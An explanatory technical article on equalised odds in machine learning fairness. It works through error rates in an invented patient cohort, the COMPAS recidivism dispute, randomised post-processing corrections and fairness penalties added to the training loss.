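# Equalised odds as a fairness constraint and as a training penalty

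## Error rates, risk scores and group differences

Equalised odds is a standard of fairness for models that make predictions about people, such as whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will repay, or the police will arrest a defendant again. A medical model meets the standard for women and men if it misses ill women as often as ill men, and raises false alarms about healthy women as often as healthy men. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the standard under that name and formally defines it as statistical independence between prediction and group, given the true outcome.

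Engineers can impose equalised odds on a finished model by adjusting its decisions, or build it into training by penalising the model for differences in error rates between groups. Both methods usually reduce accuracy, and people disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates at all.

The groups are defined by a protected attribute, the label (such as race or sex) across which someone tests a model. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take their examples from categories that United States law protects, including race, sex, religion and disability status. A model trained without the protected attribute can still make nearly the same decisions as one trained with it, because many ordinary features correlate slightly with the attribute, and enough of them together can identify a person's group quite accurately.

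### A cohort of 2,000 patients

An invented cohort has two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A 100 patients are ill, and in group B 300 are. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, so the base rates here are 10% and 30%. In formulas, the letter A stands for the protected attribute, and group A is one of its two values. A model reads each patient's record and either flags the patient as ill or doesn't. There are four possible results, depending on whether the model flags the patient and whether the patient is ill.

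| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 60 | 240 |
| Ill but not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 60 |
| Well but flagged (false positives) | 90 | 140 |
| Well and not flagged (true negatives) | 810 | 560 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ill people whom the model flags. It is 60 out of 100, or 0.60, in group A and 240 out of 300, or 0.80, in group B. Medical papers usually call the TPR sensitivity. The false negative rate is one minus the TPR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of well people whom the model flags. It is 90 out of 900, or 0.10, in group A and 140 out of 700, or 0.20, in group B. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are ill. It is 60 out of 150, or 0.40, in group A and 240 out of 380, or 0.63, in group B.

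Which group is worse off depends on which errors are counted. Ill patients do better in group B, where the model misses 20% of them, compared with 40% in group A. Well patients do better in group A, where they are half as likely to get a false alarm and any scans or drugs that follow from it. A doctor has more reason to trust a flag in group B, because 60% of the flags in group A are false.

The comparison reverses again for overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, which is 87% in group A and 80% in group B. Accuracy can mislead, though, because a model that flagged nobody in group A would be 90% accurate there and would miss every ill patient. In raw counts, the model misses more ill people in group B than in group A (60 against 40), even though it misses a smaller share of group B's ill people.

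All of these figures are correct and describe the same 2,000 decisions. How much each one matters depends partly on what happens to flagged patients. The 40 ill patients whom the model misses in group A seem to be the main problem if a flag leads to a useful treatment with few side effects, but the 140 false alarms in group B seem more serious if it leads to something people would rather avoid.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

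Models of this kind usually produce a risk score, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability of the outcome. Someone then chooses a threshold, and patients who score at or above it are flagged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that choosing the threshold is a medical decision about how many false positives to accept for each true positive.

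Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting that up to nine women with benign tumours will undergo advanced surgery for each woman with cancer who gets it. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5%, which allows 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which allows three false positives for every two true positives. Each threshold produces a different TPR and FPR from the same score.

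Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more well ones. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing). The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

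On such a plot, group A sits at an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.60, and group B at 0.20 and 0.80. The two groups could share one curve that passes through both points. The score would then separate ill people from healthy people equally well in each group, and the AUCs would be equal. The error rates would still differ, because the threshold would fall at a different place on the curve for each group.

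The AUC also depends only on the order in which the score ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a doctor following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. The altered score would lack calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and actual outcomes. With a calibrated score, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the disease.

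Poor calibration can greatly change how many people are selected for treatment, even when two scores have similar AUCs. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of two million patients. The AUCs were 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, and at the usual threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2-2011.

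Calibration within groups requires the estimated risks to match the observed rates in each group separately. Calibration across all patients together is a much weaker requirement. In the invented cohort, 400 of the 2,000 patients are ill, so a model that gave every patient a risk of 20% would be calibrated overall. But its estimate would be double the true rate for group A and two thirds of the true rate for group B.

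### What training minimises

Training a model to produce scores means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to minimise a quantity called the loss on past cases with known outcomes. A common choice for risk scores is the log loss. A patient with score r adds −ln(r) to the total if they turn out to be ill and −ln(1 − r) if they turn out to be well. This penalises confident mistakes heavily: for an ill patient, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11, while a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30.

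Most training objectives contain a second term as well, the regulariser. A typical one is the sum of the squared parameters, multiplied by a number that sets how much the term counts:

training objective = log loss + q × (sum of squared parameters)

A penalty on large parameters is meant to prevent overfitting. A model with enough freedom will fit chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones, and then do worse on new patients.

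The training loss does not depend on group membership. A missed diagnosis adds the same amount whichever group the patient belongs to, and training will fit one group less well if that lowers the total loss. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, observe that ordinary training does nothing to control how errors are distributed across groups. Like a regulariser, their remedy adds a term to the loss, and this term grows with the gap in error rates between groups.

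### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the public argument about unequal error rates goes back to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of a score called COMPAS that the news organisation ProPublica published on 23 May 2016. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS to courts and prison authorities across the United States as an estimate of how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, it informed decisions about release before trial, and judges in several states saw such scores at sentencing. The score drew on 137 questions, none of them about the defendant's race.

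The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters counted medium and high together as "higher risk", so that label is equivalent to a flag. These rates come from the counts for 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

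| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS follows the same pattern as the invented cohort, where the group with the higher base rate also has the higher TPR, FPR and PPV. But a person flagged in court can lose their liberty, so the FPR drew most of the attention. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants had more often received a low score.

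Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates, and maintained that its scales were equally accurate for both groups. Its main evidence was the result in the last row of the table, that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. It argued that even an unbiased scale produces unequal error rates when the groups have different distributions of scores. Northpointe also considered those error rates of no practical use to people working in criminal justice, presumably because an official deciding a case knows the defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend.

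ProPublica stood by its findings in a July 2016 reply. It acknowledged that black defendants were rearrested more often, but asked readers to consider the defendant's point of view. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system like this might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

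The same reply mixes up the denominators. It describes the 45% as the share of higher-risk black defendants whom the score misclassified, but it is the share of black defendants *without a new arrest* whom the score rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the error rate with that denominator is slightly higher for white defendants.

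The choice of cut-off did not create the gap in FPR between black and white defendants. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as higher risk had inflated the FPR, but ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only high scores made the disparity larger. Under that cut-off, black defendants who had no new arrest were three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts.

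ProPublica also relied on a regression in which black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for criminal history, age, gender and later arrests. Northpointe called the model misspecified. Even if it was specified correctly, the regression addresses whether similar defendants got similar scores, not how often the score was wrong about each group.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, sided with the company, concluding that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. But both sides used arrests as a proxy for crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that distorts the base rate, the error rates and the PPV, and neither side's preferred statistic corrects for it.

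Before the end of the year, four research teams working separately had concluded that no score could satisfy both sides' standards while the groups' arrest rates differed, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Northpointe declined to comment on the new papers. Officials in Broward County said they had not changed how they used the scores.

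## What equalised odds requires

Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds using the true outcome Y (1 if a patient is ill, 0 if not), the model's decision Ŷ (1 for a flag, 0 for none) and the protected attribute A. A model satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ is independent of A given Y. So anyone who already knows whether a patient is ill can learn nothing more about the patient's group from the model's decision.

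The model in the invented cohort fails this test. Group A contains 25% of the ill patients (100 of 400) but 40% of those the model misses (40 of 100). Learning that the model missed an ill patient therefore raises the probability that the patient is in group A from 25% to 40%.

When the outcome and the decision are both yes or no, the definition comes down to two equations, in which the vertical bar means "given":

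P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, group B)

The first equation requires equal TPRs and the second requires equal FPRs. The cohort's model satisfies neither. The general definition also applies to more than two groups, and to outcomes that have several categories or are continuous.

A model that satisfies equalised odds can still flag one group more often than another. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, describes the rule as letting the protected attribute affect the rate of flags only as far as the attribute correlates with the true outcome. For example, if three times as many people are ill in group B as in group A, the model may flag many more people in group B.

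According to *Classification*, researchers in educational testing worked out similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, before the term "equalised odds" existed. Richard Darlington stated a version in terms of correlation coefficients in 1971, and in 1978 Mary Lewis reviewed standards including equal true and false positive rates for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The textbook's term for the criterion is "separation", and other authors use "error rate parity" or "error-rate balance".

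### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity is a weaker standard that keeps only the first equation, so the TPRs must match but the FPRs can differ. Hardt and colleagues had in mind outcomes such as repaying a loan. Under this standard, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group, but people who would default need not. A hospital might settle for equal opportunity if a flag leads to useful treatment and a false alarm does little harm.

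The choice of positive outcome determines who benefits from equalising each rate. In the COMPAS data the positive outcome is a new arrest, and a flag harms the person who gets it. Equal TPRs would mean the score flags defendants who are later rearrested at the same rate in each group, but this would not protect defendants who have no new arrest. Protecting them requires equal FPRs, the rates that ProPublica emphasised. *Classification* describes this reversal, in which the positive outcome is the undesirable one, as a frequent source of confusion.

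### Risk scores

A risk score satisfies equalised odds if it is independent of group given the true outcome. The distribution of scores among ill patients must be the same in both groups, and likewise among well patients. Any single threshold then gives both groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The two groups' ROC curves must therefore be identical, and each threshold must fall at the same point on both.

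Two curves can have the same shape, which Hardt and colleagues call "matching", without meeting that last condition. This happens when the cohort's groups share one curve but the common threshold puts them at different points on it.

### How it differs from other standards

Withholding the protected attribute from a model does not ensure equalised odds, which restricts the model's errors rather than its inputs. COMPAS asked no question about race, yet its error rates differed widely between racial groups. The cohort's table of errors would be exactly the same if its model had never seen the group label. Withholding the label can also make equalised odds harder to achieve, because a hospital may need to treat the groups differently to equalise their error rates.

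Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever the outcomes. The cohort's model flags 15% of group A and 38% of group B, so it fails. Hardt and colleagues object that a model can meet this standard while treating one group very badly, for instance by flagging the 100 ill patients in group A and 100 well patients in group B. They also object that the standard rules out a perfect model, which would flag 10% of group A and 30% of group B.

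Equalised odds and demographic parity are incompatible here for any model of practical use. The share that a model flags in a group is

base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), but 30% of one group is ill and 10% of the other, the shares of patients flagged in the two groups differ by (0.30 − 0.10) × (TPR − FPR). That difference is zero only if the TPR equals the FPR, which means the model flags ill and well patients at the same rate.

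A fourth standard, equal outcome frequency, requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Calibration within groups is slightly stronger, because it also requires that chance to equal the score. But a score can be calibrated within groups and still violate equalised odds as badly as possible. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome, and a score gives each person their group's rate. A threshold of 20% would then flag everyone in group B and no one in group A, so the TPR and FPR would both be 1 in group B and 0 in group A.

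Hardt and colleagues see equal outcome frequency as a sign that a score makes full predictive use of the protected attribute, not that it protects anyone against discrimination. Ordinary training often achieves it without any fairness step. In *Classification*, for example, a standard model that predicted income from US census data was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. An imperfect model generally cannot meet both this standard and equalised odds when base rates differ between groups.

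The table applies these standards to the cohort's model and to a perfect one.

| | Cohort's model: group A, group B | Perfect model: group A, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | 15%, 38% | 10%, 30% |
| TPR (equal opportunity, equalised odds) | 60%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| FPR (equalised odds) | 10%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Share ill among flagged (equal outcome frequency) | 40%, 63% | 100%, 100% |
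| Share ill among unflagged (equal outcome frequency) | 5%, 10% | 0%, 0% |

Anyone can calculate every row from the eight counts in the cohort's table, without seeing how the model works. ProPublica tested COMPAS this way, using scores and arrest records. But a fair situation and an apparently unfair one can produce identical counts.

### The case for equal error rates

The perfect model in the table illustrates the first reason Hardt and colleagues give for their standard. A model that is always right has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so equalised odds never excludes it. They add that the standard becomes easier to meet as predictions improve, so improving accuracy also helps fairness. This is broadly true, but real models are imperfect, and forcing equal error rates on them can make some of their decisions worse.

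Their other reason is that equalised odds shifts the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the lender. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that a small group isn't worth the effort of understanding. Creditworthy members of that group then have trouble getting loans, and they can't improve the lender's model. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for one group limit how well the lender can do in every group, so it loses money until it collects better data or finds more informative features.

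This argument works best for lending, where the company that builds the model also loses the profit. A hospital doesn't suffer the consequences of a missed diagnosis in the same way. If it equalises error rates by missing more ill patients in group B, those patients bear much of the harm.

Hardt and colleagues want the recorded outcome to be reliable, which is doubtful for arrests. They treat a violation as a reason to investigate, and don't take a pass or a failure as proof of whether the model is fair. They recommend correcting a model's decisions only when better features and more data are not an option.

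### Correcting a finished model

The proposed correction is a form of post-processing, which changes a trained model's decisions without retraining it. Working out the new decision rule requires past data on the model's outputs, the patients' groups and the true outcomes, but applying it to a new patient requires only the model's output and the patient's group.

The simplest case starts from yes-or-no decisions. For each group, the new rule consists of two probabilities: k, the chance of keeping a flag that the model has raised, and m, the chance of adding a flag where the model raised none. They change the group's error rates as follows:

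new TPR = k × TPR + m × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = k × FPR + m × (1 − FPR)

If k and m are both 0, the rule flags nobody, and the group is at (0, 0), with the FPR written first. If both are 1, the rule flags everyone, and the group is at (1, 1). Setting k to 1 and m to 0 reproduces the model's decisions, while setting k to 0 and m to 1 reverses them all. These four settings give the corners of a four-sided region, and values in between fill it. Group A's corners are (0, 0), (0.10, 0.60), (1, 1) and (0.90, 0.40), and group B's are (0, 0), (0.20, 0.80), (1, 1) and (0.80, 0.20).

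Equalised odds puts both groups at the same point, which must therefore lie inside both regions. Many points qualify, including the useless (0, 0). To choose among them, someone has to put a cost on each kind of error and minimise the total. The cohort has 1,600 well patients and 400 ill ones, so

total cost = cost of a false alarm × 1,600 × FPR + cost of a missed case × 400 × (1 − TPR)

The total and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities (k and m for each group), so the problem is a linear programme. Standard software solves one this small almost instantly.

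The best point lies on the upper-left edge of the overlap between the regions, since moving up catches more ill patients and moving left avoids false alarms. Group A's upper edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.60) and on to (1, 1). Group B's runs from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80) and on to (1, 1). Between FPRs of 0.10 and 0.20 the edges follow these lines:

group A: TPR = 0.60 + (0.40 / 0.90) × (FPR − 0.10)

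group B: TPR = 4 × FPR

The lines cross at an FPR of 0.156 and a TPR of 0.625. To bring group A to that point, the hospital flags everyone with a probability of 6.25% and otherwise follows the model. To bring group B there, it keeps each of the model's flags with a probability of 78% and drops the rest. The average results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 62.5 | 187.5 |
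| Ill but not flagged | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| Well but flagged | 140.6 | 109.4 |
| Well and not flagged | 759.4 | 590.6 |
| TPR | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| FPR | 0.156 | 0.156 |

The change does little for ill patients in group A. The rule flags about 53 more patients in that group, but it picks them at random, and only 2.5 of them are ill. In group B it removes about 83 flags, 52.5 of them from ill patients and about 31 from well patients, who are spared a false alarm.

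This equalises the error rates with the lowest expected loss as long as a missed case is between one and nine times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, flagging nobody gives a lower loss, and above it flagging everyone does. If the two errors are equally bad, every point on the line from (0, 0) to the crossing is equally good. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes more generally that the linear programme need not have a unique solution.

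Equal opportunity would require less intervention. With a cost ratio of four to one, for example, the best rule leaves group A alone and keeps a random 75% of group B's flags. The TPR is then 0.60 in both groups, while the FPR is 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

All of this treats the error rates as known. If the cohort is a sample from a larger population, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap in TPR is wide, from about 0.09 to 0.31, mainly because group A has only 100 ill patients. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, point out that nobody can verify exact equality from a finite sample, and propose a maximum permitted gap instead. With two ill patients in one group and three in the other, for example, the measured TPRs can match only if the model catches all five or none.

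### Group thresholds and random decisions

A hospital that has the underlying risk scores can do much better than one that has only the decisions. Suppose the cohort's two groups share one ROC curve. The hospital can lower group A's threshold until its FPR is 0.20 and its TPR is 0.80, and leave group B's threshold unchanged. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.80 instead of 0.625, without any randomised decisions. The lower threshold flags the highest-scoring patients who were previously unflagged, while the correction above adds flags at random.

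If the curves differ, the method again needs randomisation. Randomly assigning each patient in a group one of two thresholds can place the group anywhere on the straight line between the corresponding points of its ROC curve. This makes the whole area between the curve and the diagonal available. The groups can then share any point below both curves, so at each FPR the lower curve limits the TPR.

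Fixed thresholds are usually not enough because each group has one threshold but two rates to match. Moving the threshold changes the TPR and the FPR together, along the group's own curve. Two groups can therefore match on both rates only where their curves cross, which may be only at the useless end points or at a point with a poor balance of errors. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) notes that the same difficulty arises with more than two groups, presumably because all the curves would have to pass through one point. Equal opportunity avoids the problem because it requires only one matching rate, which one fixed threshold per group can achieve if the score is finely graded.

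Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that a model without randomisation can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on how the features are distributed in each group, and that these conditions generally don't hold. With randomisation, any yes-or-no model that carries some information about the outcome can yield a useful predictor with equal error rates across groups. In their experiments on several datasets, the original post-processing method had the smallest violations of equalised odds among the methods compared, but not the lowest error.

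Randomised post-processing remains in use. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, a 2026 paper on behaviour that responds to classification, applies it as a first step, and the software toolkit Fairlearn includes a version. An example in the toolkit's documentation uses hospital records of patients with diabetes, where the underlying model predicts readmission. To match only the TPRs of women and men, the software flags every woman who scores above 0.110 and flags women between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of 37%. Men have a practically fixed threshold of 0.104. Fixed thresholds would be enough in theory, but on a finite dataset they produce only a limited set of rates, so the software mixes two thresholds to match the TPRs exactly.

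Equalised odds across racial groups requires much more randomness in the same example. The model predicts readmission best for Asian patients. To match their error rates to the other groups', the rule ignores an Asian patient's score 45% of the time and instead flags the patient with a probability of 51%. It ignores the score 31% of the time for Hispanic patients, 11% for African American patients and 7% for white patients. Fairlearn warns that this is "leveling down", which makes results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the others.

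Randomisation also creates odd differences between individuals. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* objects that everyone between the two thresholds has the same chance of a flag, whatever their score, while people with nearly identical scores on either side of a threshold are treated differently. In the diabetes example, women who score 0.097 and 0.109 both have a 37% chance of a flag, and a woman who scores 0.111 is certain to get one. Tang and Zhang are uneasy about chance in high-stakes decisions generally. They attribute the problem to a standard defined only for groups, and recommend finer-grained standards where individual decisions matter.

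Allowing a small difference between the groups' rates can remove the need for randomised decisions. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a linear programme that lets the rates differ by up to a chosen amount. In their example, allowing a gap of 0.05 is enough to make a fixed threshold for each group optimal. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also accepts that some uses may require a model without randomness, even if it is less accurate or mildly violates the fairness constraint.

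Even fixed thresholds can create legal problems if they differ by group. Fairlearn cautions that separate rules for different groups might count as disparate treatment under US anti-discrimination law, or as direct discrimination under EU law.

### When the correction is optimal

Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing can be as good as any other method if it starts from the Bayes optimal risk score. This score is the true probability of illness given everything in the patient's record, including the group label. Among all predictors that satisfy equalised odds, one with the lowest expected loss depends only on this score and the group label, so post-processing needs nothing else from the record.

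Any predictor that meets equalised odds can be converted into one that uses only a patient's ideal score and group. For each new patient, the converted predictor randomly picks a substitute with the same ideal score and group, then applies the original predictor to the substitute's record. Patients who share an ideal score and group are equally likely to be ill, whatever else their records contain, so the substitution leaves every error rate unchanged on average.

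No one has the ideal score in practice, so a second theorem covers approximations. Let d be the largest difference between the real and the ideal score in any group's TPR or FPR, at any threshold. If no error costs more than 1, post-processing can produce a predictor that satisfies

expected cost ≤ lowest possible expected cost under equalised odds + 2√2 × d

With d = 0.02, the extra loss is at most 0.057 per patient, or about six errors per 100 patients if each error has a loss of 1. This bound is loose, given that the cohort's model makes only 16.5 errors per 100 patients before any correction. Calculating d also requires knowing the ideal score.

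The theorems apply to scores, and Woodworth and colleagues show how badly post-processing can perform on yes-or-no decisions. In a version of their example, half the population has the outcome, the group label matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a single other feature matches it 90% of the time, independently of the label once the outcome is known. The most accurate yes-or-no model uses only the group label, flagging everyone in one group and no one in the other. Its decisions contain no information about individuals within a group, so post-processing them to equalise the error rates produces decisions no more accurate than guessing. But a model that used only the other feature would satisfy equalised odds and be right 90% of the time.

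The ideal risk score in this example would still reflect both features, so a correction that started from it would avoid the failure. But scores can fail in the same way if the designer restricts the kind of model. A linear model limited to one feature will use the group label instead of the useful feature. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, engineers need to account for equalised odds during training. Tang and Zhang prove that methods that impose it during training, with access to all the features, do at least as well as correcting a yes-or-no model afterwards.

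These counterexamples seem rare in large tables of data. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on census and medical expenditure data, with ordinary methods and five popular fairness methods that act before or during training. Some methods start from better models than others, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Cruz and Hardt therefore first "unprocessed" every model, choosing new group thresholds for accuracy alone, to see how good its underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its group thresholds to allow larger or smaller gaps in error rates.

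At every permitted gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such training can still improve the score. Cruz and Hardt suggest that post-processing did well because modern methods get close to the ideal score on tabular data. They tested datasets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows, but no images or text. A model trained on a small clinical dataset, or limited to a few variables, could be much further from the ideal score, which leaves more room for training methods to do better.

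## How the criterion becomes a penalty in the loss function

Post-processing leaves the trained model as it is. Engineers can instead change what training minimises, and Bechavod and Ligett write out the objective they would ideally use:

error rate + d₁ × |FPR gap| + d₂ × |FNR gap|

The error rate is one minus the accuracy, and each gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. The weights d₁ and d₂ set how much the gaps count. The gap in false negative rates (FNRs) is the same size as the gap in TPRs.

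The cohort's model misclassifies 330 of 2,000 patients and has gaps of 0.10 and 0.20. With both weights at 1, the objective is 0.165 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.465. The randomised correction in the previous section makes 400 errors and has no gaps, so its value is 0.20, which is better. If the two weights are equal, the correction is better whenever they are above about 0.12. But a model that flagged nobody would also make 400 errors and have no gaps, so its value would also be 0.20.

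Training can't use this objective directly. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. A tiny change in a parameter shifts every patient's score slightly, but usually no patient crosses the threshold, so the number of errors and the error rates stay the same. The slope of the error rates is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to choose a direction.

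Integer programming can search over the decisions directly, but Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* as slow and hard to scale to large datasets. Bechavod and Ligett cite a proof by Woodworth and colleagues that matching both error rates can take exponential time even for linear models. Most methods therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the error rates.

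### Gaps in mean score

The simplest surrogate replaces each rate with a mean score:

penalty = λ × [(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₀ − b₀)²]

Here a₁ and b₁ are the mean scores of ill patients in groups A and B, a₀ and b₀ are the mean scores of well patients, and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose the cohort's ill patients have mean scores of 0.37 in group A and 0.58 in group B, and its well patients have mean scores of 0.07 and 0.18. The overall mean scores are then 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B, which match the groups' base rates. The penalty is λ × (0.21² + 0.11²), or about 0.056λ.

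The slope of the penalty with respect to one ill patient's score is

group A: 2λ × (a₁ − b₁) / 100 = −0.0042λ

group B: −2λ × (a₁ − b₁) / 300 = +0.0014λ

A negative slope means that raising the score lowers the penalty. Training therefore pushes up the scores of ill patients in group A and pushes down those of ill patients in group B. The push on each patient is three times as strong in group A because that group has a third as many ill patients.

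For the groups as a whole, the difference cancels out. Raising the score of every ill patient in group A by 0.01 cuts the penalty by about 0.0042λ, and so does lowering the score of every ill patient in group B by 0.01. The penalty therefore falls by the same amount whether the model finds more of the ill people in group A or misses more of those in group B. Only the log loss differs between these two outcomes, and it may be lower for the second if the records contain little information about who is ill in group A.

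The slope for a parameter is the sum, over all patients, of each patient's slope multiplied by the amount that patient's score responds to the parameter. In logistic regression, this response is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the score. This factor is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.99, so the penalty mostly changes scores near 0.5.

The push also weakens as the gap closes. Training settles where the penalty's push, 2λ × gap, balances the opposite push from the log loss. Some gap therefore remains at any finite weight, unless closing it doesn't increase the log loss, and doubling λ roughly halves a small gap. A penalty on the absolute gap, |a₁ − b₁|, keeps the same push until the gap reaches zero. It can close the gap completely, but its slope jumps at zero, which is awkward for some optimisers. This form is still in use. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in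 Image Segmentation* (2026) includes a penalty on absolute gaps in mean predicted probability as a comparison method.

A model that gives everyone the same score has a penalty of zero. If every patient in the cohort scored 0.20, the log loss would be 0.50 per patient, so the minimum of the whole objective cannot exceed 0.50, whatever the value of λ. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) found near-constant models in practice when they tested several methods on US census data about income for *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. The methods that came close to demographic parity did so by making nearly the same prediction for everyone.

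### Gaps in margin

Bechavod and Ligett penalise the margin instead of the score. In a linear model, the margin is the weighted sum of a patient's features. It is positive if the model flags the patient and negative if it doesn't, and in logistic regression it equals the log odds of illness. Their penalties for the FPR are

absolute: |θ · x̄|

squared: (θ · x̄)²

where θ is the list of parameters and x̄ is the average record of well patients in one group minus the average record of well patients in the other. The penalties for the FNR use ill patients in the same way. Since x̄ depends only on the data, the penalty amounts to a charge for relying on features that differ between the groups among people with the same outcome. Both versions are convex, so standard solvers can find the best parameters. A gap in mean scores offers no such guarantee, because the score is an S-shaped function of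 the margin.

The full training objective is

log loss + c₁ × FPR penalty + c₂ × FNR penalty + q × (sum of squared parameters)

Bechavod and Ligett first tried the penalty on 5,000 simulated cases built like the example by Woodworth and colleagues, where the group label predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature does. With a large enough penalty, the model ignored the label and used only the other feature. Post-processing the model's yes-or-no decisions could not have achieved this.

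A logistic regression on five features predicted rearrest for 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute. The results are averages over five random splits of the data.

| | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.672 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Squared penalty on both rates | 0.661 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Absolute penalty on both rates | 0.654 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
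| Squared penalty on the FPR only | 0.664 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The squared penalty removed about 90% of each gap. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points, which is about 17 extra errors in a test set of nearly 1,600 defendants. Penalising only the FPR also closed most of the FNR gap, presumably because the same features caused both gaps.

Results on three other datasets varied with the size of the initial gaps in error rates. In predicting income, the squared penalty cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women from 0.39 to 0.09, and accuracy fell from 0.800 to 0.783. In predicting credit card default, the gaps were small from the start. In predicting who would pass the bar exam, a gap of 0.16 in false positive rates disappeared, and accuracy fell by only 0.001.

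These results depend on how the final model was selected as well as on the surrogate. Bechavod and Ligett trained models at a series of penalty weights, then chose among them using the ideal objective, computed with real error rates on the training data. A surrogate that tracked the real gaps badly at some weights could still have produced one good model.

Zafar and colleagues took a similar approach with a constraint on covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the version that Lohaus and colleagues analyse, the two quantities are the group label and the margin. The label has only two values, so

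covariance = p × (1 − p) × (mean margin in group B − mean margin in group A)

where p is the share of patients in group B. Limiting the covariance is therefore the same as limiting the gap in mean margins. Applied to everyone, this is a surrogate for demographic parity, and applied only to ill patients it is a surrogate for equal opportunity. Among the cohort's ill patients p is 0.75, so the covariance is about 0.19 times the gap.

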